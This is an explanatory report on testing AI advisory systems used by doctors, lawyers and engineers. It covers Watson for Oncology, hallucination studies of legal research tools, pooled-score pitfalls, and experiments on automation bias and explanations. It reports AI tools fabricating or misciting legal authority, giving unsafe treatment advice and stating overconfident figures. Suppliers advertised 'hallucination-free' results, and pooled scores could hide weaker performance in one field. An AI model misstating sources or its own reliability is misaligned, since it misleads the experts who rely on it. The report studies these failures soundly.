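When outcomes take years to appear, developers are tempted to score the advice against experts' opinions instead. The same experts may also write the rules and label the training cases. Whether relying on experts this way works depends on how good they are at the task.

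### When experts' opinions are a good standard

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that signs the expert can observe are reliably connected to what happens next. The expert must also have been able to learn those connections through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman had spent much of his career on errors of judgement, while Klein had studied how people such as fire commanders make good decisions quickly. They expected to disagree but mostly didn't. Larrick and Feiler give much the same requirements in *Expertise in Decision Making*.

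Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated specialists made such forecasts no better than untrained newspaper readers. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease he was predicting.

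Weather forecasting meets both conditions unusually well. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a hundred such forecasts can check whether it rained on about 70 of the days. Meteorologists have measured this kind of calibration for decades. One of them, Glenn Brier, proposed the Brier score for weather forecasts in 1950.

Even weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than they predict hail. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill *fractionated expertise* and think it is the rule in most professions. An auditor who is good at checking unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. The maker of an advisory system therefore has to decide whether experts' opinions can serve as a standard for each task, rather than for a whole field such as medicine or law.

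Bail is a difficult case because judges get no feedback on the people they detain. In 1992, James Shanteau listed court judges among the professions in which experienced people performed poorly, along with stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. An AI system that advises on bail could score 100% for agreement with judges and still be bad at predicting who will return to court.

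Software may still help where experts do badly. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared clinicians' judgements with statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, with no real difference in the other 65. A formula can use weak clues that people miss, and it always gives the same answer to the same facts. Slow feedback is also less of a problem for a learned model than for a person, because the model's makers can fit it to twenty years of records at once.

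But someone must have recorded the outcomes, and the oldest records may describe conditions that no longer exist. Before anyone builds such a formula, Kahneman and Klein require a reliable, measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, confidence in the list of variables, a benefit that justifies the cost, and little risk that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete. A reliable, measurable outcome is hard to find for a bail adviser. They think that neither experts nor formulas have much basis for predicting something like the future price of a single share.

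### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM then tried to use the technology for expert work. IBM developed Watson for Oncology with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to recommend treatments for cancer patients. Moving into even one profession was slow. According to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, engineers and doctors spent nearly six years training the system on seven types of cancer.

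Advisory Board (2018) reports that the New York hospital first used real patients' data for training and that the project later switched to synthetic cases. A synthetic case has no outcome, so a system trained on such cases can learn only what the specialists would have chosen. IBM's internal documents mentioned unsafe and inaccurate recommendations. The hospital said it believed that these had come up in testing and that no actual patient had received them.

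Most of the published evidence is about *concordance*, the share of cases in which Watson agreed with a hospital's own doctors. In a study presented in 2016, Watson's suggestions matched those of an Indian panel of oncologists for 90% of breast cancer patients, The ASCO Post reports. The study counted a match if Watson either recommended the panel's treatment or listed it "for consideration". Agreement was nearly 80% for cancer that had not spread and 45% for cancer that had. Every patient is in one of these two groups, so the overall rate can't be 90% if all three figures use the same measure. The two lower figures probably count only treatments Watson recommended outright, which would make the 90% a generous measure.

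Agreement also varied by country. IBM reported 83% agreement at a hospital in Bangkok. At one in South Korea, it reported 73% for high-risk colon cancer and 49% for certain stomach cancers, and it attributed the 49% to differences in local guidelines and available drugs. This explanation is reasonable, but it means advice based on a New York hospital's practice was often of limited use to a Korean doctor.

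High concordance wouldn't have shown whether Watson improved treatment either. If Watson's recommendation matches the doctor's in 93% of cases, it can change the treatment only in the other 7%. A study would have to find out whether Watson or the doctor was right in those cases.

Watson was also hard to keep up to date. Mark Kris, its lead trainer at the New York hospital, told Scientific American that one conference presentation had changed the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer within a week. Updating Watson meant adding new literature and cases. IBM later withdrew the product. The cost of updating it and its poor fit with local practice may well have contributed, but commercial reasons could have mattered as much.

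### Legal research tools

A legal research tool looks up cases and statutes before its language model writes an answer. In 2023 and 2024, suppliers claimed that this avoided made-up law, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), using 202 questions they had registered in advance. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly cited a source as supporting a statement.

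The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. The best, Lexis+ AI, answered 65% of them accurately. Many of the errors involved real cases. One Westlaw answer cited a Supreme Court decision as support for the opposite of what the Court had held, which a lawyer would notice only by reading the decision. These results are for the products as of spring 2024 and are now out of date.

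*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026) is the most recent measurement of this kind. It examined eight systems built by researchers, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four language models. The 317 test questions were partly in English, on the European Union's data protection law, and partly in French, on a national civil code. Depending on the system, between 8.3% and 48.3% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or failed to support. The table shows the two systems that used GPT-5, the newest model in the test.

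| Search method and measure | Data protection law | Civil code |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search: unsupported or contradicted | 20.1% | 8.3% |
| Keyword search: contradicted only | 10.7% | 16.6% |
| Search by meaning: unsupported or contradicted | 36.2% | 22.0% |
| Search by meaning: contradicted only | 5.3% | 20.8% |

Both systems did better on the civil code by the first measure and better on data protection law by the second. The figures for keyword search on the civil code also look impossible, because more answers contain a contradicted claim (16.6%) than contain a claim that is either contradicted or unsupported (8.3%). The two measures must have labelled some claims differently. A maker trying to show that its tool works equally well in both areas of law could therefore get quite different results depending on the method of checking.

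The 2026 figures can't show whether commercial tools have improved since 2024, because the systems, the questions and the law were all different. The questions that best test whether a tool handles local rules are those that depend on a particular jurisdiction or date, and they made up only 3 of the 317 questions in the newer test, compared with 70 of the 202 in the older one. Lawyers have good reason to keep checking. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and courts have sanctioned lawyers for this.

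### The case for a general model

Watson's trainers had to train it on one type of cancer at a time. Developers now train large language models on text from almost every field, so the same model can answer questions from both doctors and lawyers. If it answers both well, a developer could enter a new field by adding that field's documents and rules, without years of training.

There is good evidence from medicine and law that one system can advise experts in many fields. In Johnson's test, GPT-5.5 agreed closely with US recommendations on preventive care. In July 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared ChatGPT and three specialised legal products with lawyers on 200 legal research questions. The lawyers could use any research tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians, who didn't know who had written each answer, gave the four AI products 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. ChatGPT's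 answers were as accurate as those of the specialised products, at 80%, but its sources were weaker. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash, a small general model, could identify what a cited case had decided from five options 88.2% of the time.

These are strong results for models that nobody built for one profession, but the tests made the work easier. The Vals AI questions specified which jurisdiction's law to search, and the products got no follow-up questions. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. Suppliers could also withdraw before publication, at least one was a Vals AI customer, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing.

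Most tests also include the right answer among the options, but a lawyer's search may not turn up the right case. Demir replaced the correct option in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions with a similar statement from another case, and added "none of these" as a choice. Six general language models still picked one of the wrong cases in 38% to 86% of those questions. Most of the six were small, and those with a reasoning setting ran at a low one, so the strongest models might do better.

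Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, made this mistake in 30% of the questions. But it chose "none of these" for 26% of the questions that had a correct answer, while Gemini did so for fewer than 8%. A law firm that used Jev instead of Gemini would have about 130 fewer wrong citations and at least 660 more needless checks. Counting only these errors, Jev is the better choice if a wrong citation does more than about five times as much harm as a needless check, though the threshold may be somewhat higher. Demir knows of no estimate of that ratio for legal research. Gemini would be better for a task in which wrong answers do little harm.

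Results also vary within a profession. For *AI Legal Performance Is Converging on Routine Work* (2026), the legal services company Percipient had experienced lawyers grade ten versions of leading models. Nine scored within eight points of each other on document review, but the models were up to 37 points apart on whether an insurance policy covered a claim. This is another example of fractionated expertise, and a firm that chose a model for its document review score could get poor insurance advice. The source is a press release from a company that sells such evaluations, so there is reason for some caution about the exact figures.

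None of these tests followed a case to its outcome. Medicine and law also have a huge published literature, so results in those fields are weak evidence about tasks such as inspecting parts, where much of the knowledge is in private maintenance records.

### Why a pooled score misleads

A maker that serves several fields may advertise a single score for all of them. Suppose it tests its system on 9,000 medical cases and 1,000 engineering cases.

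| Field | Cases | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9,000 | 8,550 | 95% |
| Engineering | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| Both | 10,000 | 9,150 | 91.5% |

The 91.5% figure is correct, but it doesn't match the system's accuracy in either field. An engineer who relies on it will expect about 1 in 12 recommendations to be wrong, when 2 in 5 actually are.

A pooled score can also rise while accuracy in one field falls. If an update raises medical accuracy to 96% and lowers engineering accuracy to 55%, the pooled score rises to 91.9%. A maker that released every version with a higher pooled score would release this update.

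Comparisons between suppliers are just as unreliable. Suppose a rival's system is right 96% of the time in medicine and 65% in engineering, which is better than the first system in both fields. If the rival tested it on equal numbers of cases from the two fields, its pooled score would be 80.5%, and it would look much worse.

Pooling cases also hides overconfidence. If the first system states 91.5% confidence in every recommendation, it is perfectly calibrated across all 10,000 cases but overconfident by 31.5 percentage points in engineering.

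### What a maker should show in a new field

Good results in medicine are some evidence that the antibiotic adviser's software is reliable and that its language model can read professional notes. Before offering the system to aircraft engineers, the maker also needs evidence about cracked parts in particular:

1. A description of the task that names the parts, the materials and the people who will decide. "Engineering advice" is too broad to test.
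2. A reference standard that doesn't depend on the system's own advice. For example, a laboratory could examine a random sample of parts, including some that the system would have passed. If the standard is experts' opinions, the maker should show that those experts get prompt and clear feedback on this task.
3. Separate scores for this task, next to the scores of engineers working without the system and of a simple rule such as "replace any part with a crack longer than 2 mm". The cases should include some from airlines that played no part in building the system.
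4. Calibration measured on cracked parts, and a referral limit that reflects what a missed crack and a needless repair actually cost.
5. Results on cases where the system ought to withhold advice, such as a part whose inspection record is incomplete or whose manual has been replaced.
6. A named person who will update the rules when a manual changes, and a deadline for doing it.

In some fields, this evidence won't be available for years because the outcomes take that long. A maker could start in those fields with a narrower service whose results people can check right away. A legal tool could find relevant cases and show the passage that supports each claim, without predicting who will win. An engineering tool could look up the crack limit for a given part in the current manual and leave the engineer to decide what to do about a crack.

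## Do experts notice when the advice is wrong?

An engineer who makes the final decision on a cracked part can correct the system's mistakes only by noticing them. If the system took the crack limit from an old manual, the number looks ordinary, and the engineer needs some reason to doubt it. Researchers have tested how often experts notice wrong advice by mixing it with correct advice. Specialists, including those with long experience, followed much of the wrong advice. In other tests, people rejected good advice, which gets less attention because the resulting mistake looks like the person's own.

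### How to score reliance

In the clearest test, the expert answers a case alone, sees the system's advice, and then gives a final answer. If the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right, there are four possible outcomes. The outcomes below follow *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), which took the scheme from work by Schemmer and colleagues.

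| | Expert keeps the first answer | Expert switches to the system's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right, system wrong | Rightly keeping | Wrongly switching (over-reliance) |
| Expert wrong, system right | Wrongly keeping (under-reliance) | Rightly switching |

*Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in the first row where the expert rightly keeps their own answer. *Relative AI-reliance* is the share of cases in the second row where the expert rightly switches to the AI's answer. An expert who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100% on both.

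Two hypothetical doctors each use the antibiotic adviser to treat 1,000 patients. Each doctor's first choice matches the adviser's for 800 patients and differs for 200. Among those 200, the adviser is right 150 times and the doctor 50 times.

| | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly switches | 110 | 90 |
| Wrongly keeps | 40 | 60 |
| Rightly keeps | 40 | 20 |
| Wrongly switches | 10 | 30 |
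| Relative AI-reliance | 73% | 60% |
| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 40% |
| Final agreement with the adviser | 92% | 92% |

Both doctors end up agreeing with the adviser for 92% of their patients, but in the disputed cases the first doctor makes 50 mistakes and the second makes 90. The second doctor switches 60% of the time whether the adviser is right or wrong, and so accepts 60% of the right advice and rejects 40% of the wrong advice. These two rates add up to 100%, as they do for a doctor who always switches (100% and 0%) or never does (0% and 100%). A total above 100% shows that the doctor has some ability to tell good advice from bad.

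Agreement alone is therefore not a useful measure of reliance. A figure of 92% can mean that the system is good, that the doctor gives in easily, or that the two would have chosen the same drug anyway. Questionnaires about trust have a similar weakness. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people may trust a system simply because it agrees with them.

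The two rates leave out the 800 patients for whom the doctor and adviser agreed from the start. Nobody can tell whether the doctor relied on the adviser in those cases. If both were wrong about 30 of those patients, the agreement probably made the doctor more confident in a bad choice, and neither rate would measure that effect.

The expert's first answer may also stop being independent as they get used to the system. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 members of the public to decide whether imaginary patients had a cold, flu or dengue fever. They got help from a model trained on balanced data and from one trained on data with too many dengue cases. People became better over time at judging when to rely on the balanced model, but the other model disrupted this learning. The researchers also noticed that repeated use could shift the answers people gave before they saw any advice. An expert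 who has absorbed a system's error will agree with it from the start, so the case will not count towards the score.

### Experiments that planted wrong advice

Many experiments compare how well people do when the advice is right and when it is wrong, without asking for an answer before they see the advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

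| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. These figures show accuracy with correct and incorrect suggestions, but not accuracy without suggestions. If the radiologists would have scored 65% on their own, some of the gap came from correct suggestions raising their scores.

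A newer study includes that missing comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on work by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, published in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers examined mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial product that marks suspicious areas. In 14 of the 60 cases in the final set, the product's advice was wrong because it had failed to mark a cancer. The readers' median sensitivity on these cases was 71% alone and 39% with the product. Eye tracking showed that they also fixated slightly less often on these cases with the product, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47.

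False marks did much less harm. In the 14 cases where the product wrongly marked something as suspicious, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% with AI, so they seem to have dismissed many of the marks. But both results mean that readers called back fewer women in the second round. Part of the drop in sensitivity might therefore come from a general reluctance to call women back rather than from trusting the product when it marked nothing.

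*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* also included a baseline, and found that experience could fully protect readers from the AI's false alarms. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. In the cases where the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without its help, but only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. The figures imply only about three readers at each level, so one expert who was unusually resistant to the AI's advice could account for much of the difference from the mammography result.

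Experts can read an image correctly and still make the wrong decision. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* examined simulated cases in which trainee radiologists received a wrong risk estimate from an AI. When the trainees had put such a case in the correct category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI 19.4% of the time. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. The trainees may have treated the estimate as extra information about the patient, which would have been reasonable if the estimate had been accurate. An evaluator who scored only how they read the images would have missed this harm.

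In a 2026 preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, 225 physicians made harmful choices in 49.4% of targeted decisions under deliberately misleading advice, against 2.0% otherwise, according to Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*

Doctors also make many mistakes without AI. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which clinicians chose treatments for hard cases of sepsis, each working on one case without AI advice. Five experts had scored every possible choice beforehand. The unaided clinicians picked an optimal treatment in 106 of 225 decisions (47.1%), and as a group they chose about eight different treatments for a typical case. Without this baseline, a researcher might blame bad advice for errors that clinicians would have made anyway.

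Experts also appear to handle wrong advice better when researchers haven't planted the errors. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians revised their plans after reading an AI system's actual recommendations. They adopted only some of them, rarely changed a plan for the worse, and used the AI most for hospital and specialist cases outside their own field. Their adherence to recommended practice rose to 70.0%. With so few physicians, the study can't rule out rare but serious mistakes, but it does show that a doctor can benefit from a system on balance while remaining vulnerable to its errors.

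### When the patients' outcomes contradict the system

Unlike the people in most of these tests, practising doctors can see what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether this helps them notice wrong advice. Physicians recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, each treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

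The classification was useless because the drug had the same effect on both groups. In the first experiment it helped both groups equally, and in the second it helped neither. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
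| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Gave the drug to "high sensitivity" patients | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| Gave the drug to "low sensitivity" patients | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the average physician withheld a useful drug from about 13 of the 30 patients in the "low sensitivity" group. Treating those 13 would have produced six or seven more recoveries.

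The physicians' choices helped to hide the error, in a small version of a self-fulfilling prediction. On these averages, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and about 14 of the 30 others would recover, because more of the first group got the drug. A physician who compared recoveries in the two groups would conclude that the AI was right. The physician could see the error only by comparing the treated patients in each group, 70% of whom recovered in both.

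That explanation doesn't work for the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered whatever the physician did. The average physician left 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them get better. Physicians still rated the useless drug at 47 for that group and 68 for the other. People often credit a treatment when both the treatment and recovery are common. The labels clearly caused the gap of about 20 points between the two groups, but every physician saw them, so the experiment can't show how much physicians would have overrated the drug without any AI.

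In the first experiment, the physicians' general attitudes to AI made no clear difference to how they gave the drug, and neither did how reliable they thought this system was. Asking doctors what they think of AI may therefore not help a hospital identify those who are vulnerable to wrong advice.

Vinas and colleagues suggest, more charitably, that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable at first. Doctors learn to follow tested classification systems, and these participants knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories to consult, and were not told whether the AI had been validated. This is a fair defence of the early treatment decisions, but it is less convincing for the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes. Participants also reported their own profession, which the researchers could not verify. A 2025 version of the experiment with ordinary internet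 users produced the same pattern, so medical training offered no visible protection.

### When experts reject good advice

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, uses the term "algorithmic aversion" for the opposite of automation bias. The more common term, "algorithm aversion", usually refers to people losing faith in a system after seeing it make a mistake, even though it still does better than they do.

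If the antibiotic adviser is right for 90% of patients and a doctor working alone is right for 80%, a doctor who ignores the adviser for the next 200 patients after one bad recommendation will make about 20 extra mistakes. These extra mistakes are hard to identify, because a hospital investigating one will see a doctor's poor choice and may never look up the good advice the doctor turned down.

Experts are sometimes right to ignore a system. When only 16% of a ward's alarms are true, a nurse who doubts each one is usually right. Researchers can identify under-reliance only by checking whether the rejected advice was correct.

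*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) measured errors in both directions during two trivia tournaments. The 23 human players were experienced competitors, and some had appeared on national game shows. The 16 AI teammates used models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and were right on 30% to 80% of the questions. In one part of the game, the players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The researchers recorded 1,440 of these decisions.

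The teams missed correct AI answers (under-reliance) in 3.9% of opportunities, and wrong suggestions misled them in 1.7%. Under-reliance was highest, at 64.5%, when one of the AI teammates repeated the humans' own wrong answer. The jump from 3.9% suggests that the two percentages have different bases, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size. Skilled teams were especially prone to this error. In 5.5% of cases, teams reached the right answer when neither they nor the AI had it at first, a benefit of working together that the four outcomes leave out.

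In the other part of the game, an AI teammate could answer on its own, and the human players could mute it. After a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI. Muting was usually a good decision, even though it looks like algorithm aversion. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AI teammates active. The exception was a strong team that muted too readily.

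Teams had more trouble with timing, and most were slow to lose trust in the AI. Only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, as calculated afterwards with full knowledge of the questions, while 73% came too late, when the AI might already have lost the team points. The other 18% came too early and were further off, by almost 10 questions on average in a game of 20.

Similarly, an expert's own confidence protects correct answers from bad advice but also makes wrong ones harder to correct. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve puzzles and rate their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing an AI's answer. Each extra point of confidence cut the odds of switching to a conflicting answer by about 42%.

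### Do explanations help?

Attempts to improve reliance on AI advice have had mixed results. Among the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found a positive effect, five a negative one, and six no clear effect. Researchers have studied explanations more closely than any other remedy, but many experiments show participants the explanation and the prediction together, so an effect of the prediction may be mistaken for an effect of the explanation.

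Cohen and colleagues tested the effects of an AI's answer and of an explanation separately. They gave 27 people a set of visual puzzles, each a grid of patterns with one panel missing. Participants first answered alone. They could revise their answer after seeing the AI's, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph by the 2025 language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the areas that had influenced another model.

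| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After its answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After its explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer produced the whole improvement. The explanation made people more confident but no more accurate, which is a problem for doctors who need to check for errors.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which specialists showed much the same pattern of accuracy. Thirty-five neurosurgeons were right on 82.5% of brain scans without help, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The second increase was too small to distinguish from chance. The neurosurgeons always followed this order, so some of the first increase may have come from looking at the scan a second time.

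A better test of an explanation is whether it helps experts notice bad advice. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan. The team showed 457 clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked what had caused it. The clinicians were about 73% accurate without AI. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with a heatmap of the X-ray.

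The researchers also built biased models, such as one that gave a high chance of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With heatmaps the drop was 9.1 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which should have revealed the bias. Jabbour thinks clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it implies. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but the viewer has to work out what the model detected there. The ribs lie over the lungs on a chest X-ray, so a heatmap that highlights bone can look as if it is highlighting an infection.

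Explanations did help with one kind of task, logic questions. In a further experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and the researchers chose questions so that 60% of its answers were right.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed its right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
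|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Anyone who copied every AI answer would have scored 60%, and only the group that saw the AI's own explanations did better. The other three groups lost more by rejecting right answers than they gained by correcting wrong ones. With the AI's explanations, people rejected fewer right answers and corrected more wrong ones, but they still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

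On the visual puzzles, a separate group of participants who saw the language model's explanations corrected 16.2% of its wrong answers, the lowest figure of any group. The differences between groups could be due to chance. The most likely reason for the contrast is that a reader can check each step of a verbal argument against the question, while a description of shapes is harder to compare with the picture. If so, the antibiotic adviser would help a doctor more by stating that the patient has no recorded allergy than by breaking down its 6% resistance estimate, because the doctor can ask the patient about allergies.

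### Confidence figures and cited sources

RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* reports Dratsch's suggestion that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias, but his experiment didn't test this. The evidence from elsewhere is weak. In the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues found that people who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's wrong answers, more than any other group, but the difference could be due to chance. This group's overall accuracy was 60.5%, about what they would have scored by copying the AI. On the LSAT questions, the group that saw probabilities had the lowest accuracy.

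Even a well-calibrated confidence figure can mislead an expert who disagrees with the adviser. Suppose the adviser states 90% confidence for each of 1,000 patients and is right about 900 of them. A good doctor independently makes the same choice for 850, of whom 830 get the right drug. In the remaining 150 cases, the adviser can be right about only 70 patients, or 47%. The doctor still sees 90% on the screen in these cases, but should treat it as roughly an even chance. Gor and colleagues found this problem in their tournaments, where using the AI's confidence to choose between conflicting human and AI answers worked hardly better than guessing. A maker could reduce the problem by measuring calibration separately on cases where experts disagree with the system.

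Probabilities were more useful when a rule applied them than when a person did. Cohen and colleagues took the puzzle answers from the group that had seen probabilities and calculated the effect of using the AI's first choice whenever it was far ahead of the second, and the human's answer otherwise. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. They did the calculation afterwards on the same answers, so the gain may be smaller with new participants. The rule would also let the AI overrule the expert in some cases, and whether it should is a separate question.

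Experts can check advice directly if it cites sources and they read them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier study in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it listed sources, but opened any of them only 22–28% of the time. The presence of respectable sources may have mattered more than their content. The researchers in that study had chosen correct sources, but a system that cites a real guideline for wrong advice would look just as respectable.

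Warren and colleagues put the evidence inside the program, where users could open it with one click. They asked 208 online workers to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Participants said the evidence was the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong, but they used it less when the program also gave an explanation. Their reports that the evidence was useful don't prove that it improved their decisions. The participants were also members of the public checking news claims, and busy specialists may behave differently.

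In the trivia tournaments, Gor and colleagues found that explanations citing particular clues in the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But players also trusted explanations because they contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, which were not the features that predicted a right answer.

In trial sessions, Warren and colleagues saw people become so absorbed in reading the evidence that they ignored the AI. The researchers later set a limit of five minutes per claim. A doctor who spent that long checking each of 20 recommendations a day would need an extra hour and forty minutes. Checking sources is therefore practical only for a few important decisions, though the program could help by showing the relevant sentence instead of a link to forty pages.

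Marks on an image also seem to slow people down. AuntMinnie reports that in the Nottingham study, the median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. That difference adds up to half an hour over 200 mammograms. Some of it may be because the images with many marks were harder to read.

### Answering first, and training

An expert who writes down an answer before seeing the advice can compare the two. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes a researcher, Xu, who found in experiments that people who saw the AI's recommendation first deferred to it more. Physicians did this too, and the effect was especially strong when a language model's explanation came first. This is a good reason to hide the advice until the doctor has committed to a decision.

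The trivia teams had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, and wrong suggestions rarely misled them. But they also stuck with wrong answers of their own, and people who feel sure of a first answer are less likely to switch. Committing first may therefore reduce over-reliance on the AI but increase under-reliance. The tournaments had no group that saw the AI's suggestion first, so we can't tell from them how large this trade-off is. It would be worth making where following bad advice is more dangerous than missing good advice, as with a drug that could kill an allergic patient.

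Recording a verdict before seeing the advice adds only seconds if the radiologist would examine the whole image anyway. But if the system is meant to save the radiologist from examining every image, this step removes most of the saving. A hospital could require this step only for cases above some level of risk. The first verdicts would also let the hospital calculate both reliance rates, which it can't do from final decisions alone.

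Less evidence supports training. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, an experiment with 175 students who classified imaginary tissue samples, reports that a warning made people less likely to pick up an AI's bias. An on-screen warning is easy to add, but students doing an unfamiliar task are more likely to read it than doctors who see it many times a day. RSNA lists two more of Dratsch's untested suggestions: teaching users how the system reaches its conclusions and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions.

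Practice may help people notice wrong advice more than warnings do. Over successive rounds of the trivia tournaments, the teams' share of wrong answers in the part with AI suggestions fell from 28% to 18%. The physicians in the drug experiments also got feedback after every decision but failed to learn from it. This may be because trivia players find out whether the AI's answer was right, while the physicians learned only whether a patient had recovered, which could have happened with or without the drug. If so, doctors would learn more from reviewing past cases in which laboratory tests had established the right answer, including some where the system was wrong, than from using the system on the ward.

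### How far these results apply to real work

A written case leaves out much of what helps an expert catch a mistake. A doctor at the bedside can question the patient, order another test, or ask a colleague. But the doctor also has other patients waiting, which could make bad advice harder to catch than in an experiment. Nobody can say in general which effect is stronger.

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices instead of experts, and seven of the 22 simulated the AI instead of using a real one. Participants in the experiments by Cohen and colleagues also had no professional training in the puzzles and logic questions they solved, so the results show how explanations can affect reasoning but are weaker evidence of how a radiologist or judge would respond.

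The error rates are also unrealistically high. The simulated mammography system was wrong on 12 of the last 40 images, one reason *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions against applying the study's figures directly to practice. Frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious. If a system is wrong once in 100 cases, an expert may stop looking for errors long before the first one appears, and so could miss a larger share of them, even though the total harm is lower.

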